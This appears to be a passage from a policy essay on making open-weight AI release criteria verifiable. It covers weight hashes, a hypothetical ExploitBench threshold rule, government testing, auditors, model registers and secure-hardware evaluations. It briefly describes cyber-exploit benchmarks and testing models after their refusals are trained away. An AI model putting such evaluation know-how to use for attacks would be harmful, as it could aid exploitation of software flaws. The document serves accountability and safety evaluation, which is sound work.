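A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash alongside its test results, anyone who later downloads the weights can recalculate it and check that the two match. Only an exact copy will match, so a compressed version needs its own hash.

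For hosted models, proving that a company deploys the same model it tested requires secure hardware on the developer's side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a way to do this was one to four years away. With open weights, outsiders can already calculate the hash of the published files on an ordinary computer.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the developer ran the test or reported it honestly. Secure hardware could help here too. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware calculates the hash of the weights when the model starts and signs a record linking that hash to each later output. For open weights, it is simpler for someone else to repeat the test. They should compare scores rather than the exact text, because processors can round numbers differently depending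 on the order in which they add them, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes.

Hashes can also show that a document existed by a certain date without revealing its contents. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for gpt-oss but did not share them. If OpenAI had published a hash of the thresholds before testing, it could later have shared them with METR and proved that they hadn't changed.

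A company could exploit this method by hashing several documents with different thresholds and revealing only the convenient one. A public log that accepts one entry per model would prevent this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. An agency would sign a list of hashes for the approved model and scoring rules when it adopts its policy, and store the list in a public log so that it can't change the rules retroactively.

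A log can preserve the history of a policy in the same way. Version-control software such as Git already identifies each saved version by a hash of its content. But the owner of a repository can delete it, so someone outside the company should keep a copy, as a GitHub user did with Microsoft's VibeVoice page.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI published the full GLM-5.3 weights only once "safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". This reasonably describes a careful release, but as a criterion it would be almost impossible to break, because the developer decides which evaluations to run and when they are complete. The evaluations would also count as complete even if the model failed all of them.

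A checkable version needs a specific test. One candidate for cyberattacks is ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The rule below is an invented example, and no developer has adopted it:

> Before we publish any model's weights, we will run ExploitBench once on the final files, without filters and after training away the model's refusals. We will allow 300 messages per task. If the model achieves arbitrary code execution on more than 4 of the 41 tasks, we will not publish its weights for at least six months. Our head of safety will sign the result. We will post the result, its date, the full settings and the hash of the files at least 14 days before we publish the weights. Changes to this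 rule will apply only to models we have not begun to test.

A model could fail this test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The rule would probably have allowed Kimi K3's release but not that of the stronger models.

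The rule also makes it clear what would count as evidence against the developer:

| What outsiders find | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The developer uploaded the weights less than 14 days after posting the result, or posted no result | It broke the rule |
| It reported 5 or more successes and uploaded the weights within six months | It broke the rule |
| The published files have a different hash | It did not publish the files it said it had tested |
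| The result has no signature from the head of safety | It skipped the approval or failed to record it |
| Several outside testers score the model well above 4 | The reported result is probably wrong, or the developer ran the test badly |

A slightly higher score from one outside test would be weak evidence that the reported score was wrong. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each of 41 tasks, it would score six or more about 22% of the time, but nine or more less than 2% of the time. A single score of six is therefore compatible with an honest report of four, but repeated scores of nine are not.

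A developer can also pass by luck if it repeats the test. A model with a 30% chance of passing any one run has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five. The rule therefore specifies a single run, though outsiders would still need a way to know that the developer hadn't run the test privately beforehand.

Test settings can also affect a model's score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt format that Z.AI recommended. The model's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in one of CAISI's July publications and 24% in another. A developer close to a threshold could choose the settings that gave the lower score, unless it had fixed them in advance.

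### Evo 2: a condition about training data

Some conditions concern what a developer leaves out of a model. One example is Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded some viral sequences from the training data. They also released that data, as *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) notes, so outsiders can search it for the excluded sequences.

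Outsiders can also use the weights to examine whether the exclusion limited what the model can do, as researchers did in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). Performance alone can't prove what was in the data, because a model might do badly on a subject for reasons unrelated to the exclusion, or do well by generalising from related material.

Most developers make such claims harder to check. Casper and colleagues observe that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered out, which makes results hard to compare. If a developer can't publish its training data, it could still give an auditor access to the data and the filtering rules.

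### Who could do the checking

| Route | Can test the exact published files | Can see internal approvals | Can reveal unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of published models | Yes | No | No |
| Outside assessment paid for by the developer | Yes | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| Auditor with confidential access | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least to the auditor |
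| Register of withheld and delayed models | No | Only what the developer files | Yes |
| Whistleblower | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Government testing of open-weight models already happens. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private software test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

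CAISI also tested cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, areas where Z.AI had reported no results. The RAND review suggests that such gaps are common. CAISI did not test the model with its refusals removed, so its safeguard results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. It named the compressed version it tested but did not give a hash.

The Kimi K3 assessment came closer to a check before release. Moonshot AI, the developer, launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published their results on 23 July, although hosted access limited the tests they could run. Without a hash, readers couldn't confirm that the hosted model was the one Moonshot planned to publish. AISI said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it intended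 to test the model again once the weights were out.

Neither agency said it could have stopped the release. Governments can check a developer's claims about a model much more easily than they can check whether the developer followed its own procedure.

**Commissioned assessments** can cover more, but the developer chooses the assessor and usually the timing. DeepSeek set a good precedent by giving up control over Concordia AI's findings, though that assessment came after the release.

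Auditors with confidential access could check the steps that leave no trace in the weights. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews of whether a company has followed its own framework. In the simplest version, an accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. The most thorough version adds subject experts, staff interviews and technical systems. The company publishes a summary and delays some actions until it complies in key areas.

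The power to delay a release is essential for open-weight models, because a company can't act on a bad review after publishing the weights. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for the more demanding versions of their proposal. But an annual review might not find that a company broke its rule until people had been using the model for months. Open-weight developers would do better to have a short review before each major release.

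In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

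They recommend that audit findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance because the company has changed the model. This is partly easier with open weights, since a published file never changes. But the tools for modifying the file improve, so a finding about what an attacker could do with it still needs an expiry date.

**A register of withheld and delayed models** would help document unannounced refusals to release a model. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends national registers of AI models and notes that public ones offer the most accountability, while confidential ones are easier to set up and meet less resistance from companies.

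Developers could record their release decisions in a register. A developer would file a confidential entry when it began testing a model for release, then mark the model as released, delayed or withheld, with a reason. The public would see only the totals and the broad reasons. Outsiders could then distinguish a company that had withheld three of its ten models from one that had trained only seven and released them all. A company could make itself look more cautious by registering models it never meant to release, so an auditor would have to check some of the entries.

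Whistleblowers can report what a company leaves out of its records. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, but warn that staff may censor themselves. California's SB 53 gives some employees legal protection. A precise criterion strengthens their position, because someone who knows that a required test never took place can report that fact, not just an opinion that the company was careless.

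The best combination is probably a public test that anyone can repeat, an auditor who checks the internal steps, and a register of models that are never released. Government testers can then focus on the most capable releases and on tests too sensitive to publish.

### What recent proposals recommend

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
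|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions | Restrict access or release the model in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

Under the framework, developers need to test the effects of hostile fine-tuning before an open-weight release. They should also repeat the affected tests after a material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method. This rule would probably have required Mistral to repeat some tests on the final version of Large 4.

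Each zone has a stated consequence, but the boundaries between zones are hard to check. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the model's capability, the likely attackers, the setting in which people use it and society's ability to cope. They prefer "a holistic judgment" to a separate test for each. This avoids false precision, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and an outsider couldn't show that either was wrong. Developers could keep the overall judgement but also specify a few results that would automatically put a model in the red zone.

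*Beyond the Binary* recommends taking some of the decision away from developers. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would prepare a plan for staged release. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, similar to how researchers must apply for access to some medical databases. Others might use it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights.

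Shared thresholds would stop each company from setting its own pass mark and would make releases easier to compare. However, the report acknowledges that the institutes have different priorities, and national governments may disagree about acceptable risk. Vetted downloads also work only if nobody leaks the files, and Meta lost control of the first LLaMA through a leak.

### Cost to small developers

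Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed costs of reviews could make them too expensive for small companies. But a small team can put most parts of a checkable criterion in place in an afternoon by publishing a rule, naming the person who decides, calculating a hash and dating its results.

Running an existing test can also be cheap. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI estimated that one long attempt at it cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Designing such a test, or retraining a large model for misuse, costs far more.

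Tse and colleagues recommend simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier. A small developer could use one inexpensive public test to show that its model belongs in that group, and pay for further work only if the score was unexpectedly high.

### Tests that reveal hazards

Publishing a detailed test of biological weapons knowledge could help an attacker and would let developers train their models to pass it. CAISI keeps the biology questions in its own safeguard tests private. A developer could do the same while publishing the test's name, the number of questions, the threshold, the score and a hash of the questions. A government institute could then repeat the test and confirm that the developer hadn't swapped the questions for easier ones.

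The public has to trust whoever holds the questions. Secure hardware may eventually reduce the need for that trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes evaluations in which the tester can't see the weights, the developer can't see the questions, and both learn only the result. Researchers have built prototypes. Such evaluations would be most useful before a release, while the weights are still secret.

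### Thresholds that age quickly

A fixed score can soon become irrelevant. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched the cyber capabilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A criterion that a developer reviews once a year could therefore miss an entire generation of models. Developers should give each threshold an expiry date and publish no new weights under it after that date.

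Developers could also define the release threshold separately from any one test. CAISI places models and tasks on a common scale, using a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On its published charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them.

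A developer could set its limit at a certain number of points. When tasks become too easy, it could replace them with harder ones, after using models already on the scale to measure the new tasks' difficulty. But the method reduces a model's cyber ability to one number, although a model may be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. The estimate for Kimi K3 was also less certain than the others, because it came from only one benchmark.

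### An incentive to promise less

The most serious objection to checkable criteria is that, like legally binding ones, they may encourage companies to promise less. Better records alone don't solve this problem. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. A company with an undemanding framework could easily pass a compliance review.

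*Beyond the Binary* proposes that safety institutes, rather than developers, set a minimum standard. Governments could also reward stronger criteria. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that the US government promise to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet objective standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. Hedlin thinks the fund would need tens of billions of dollars. The promise would give developers a commercial reason to accept demanding tests, but also a reason to train their models specifically to pass them, so the government would have to keep some of the tests private.

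Precision also makes weak promises easier to recognise. Readers can compare a limit of 4 successful attacks with a limit of 15, but few can tell how much protection "appropriate safety evaluations" provide. If a company raised its limit from 4 to 15 shortly before a release, the public history would show the change, and the company would have to explain it.
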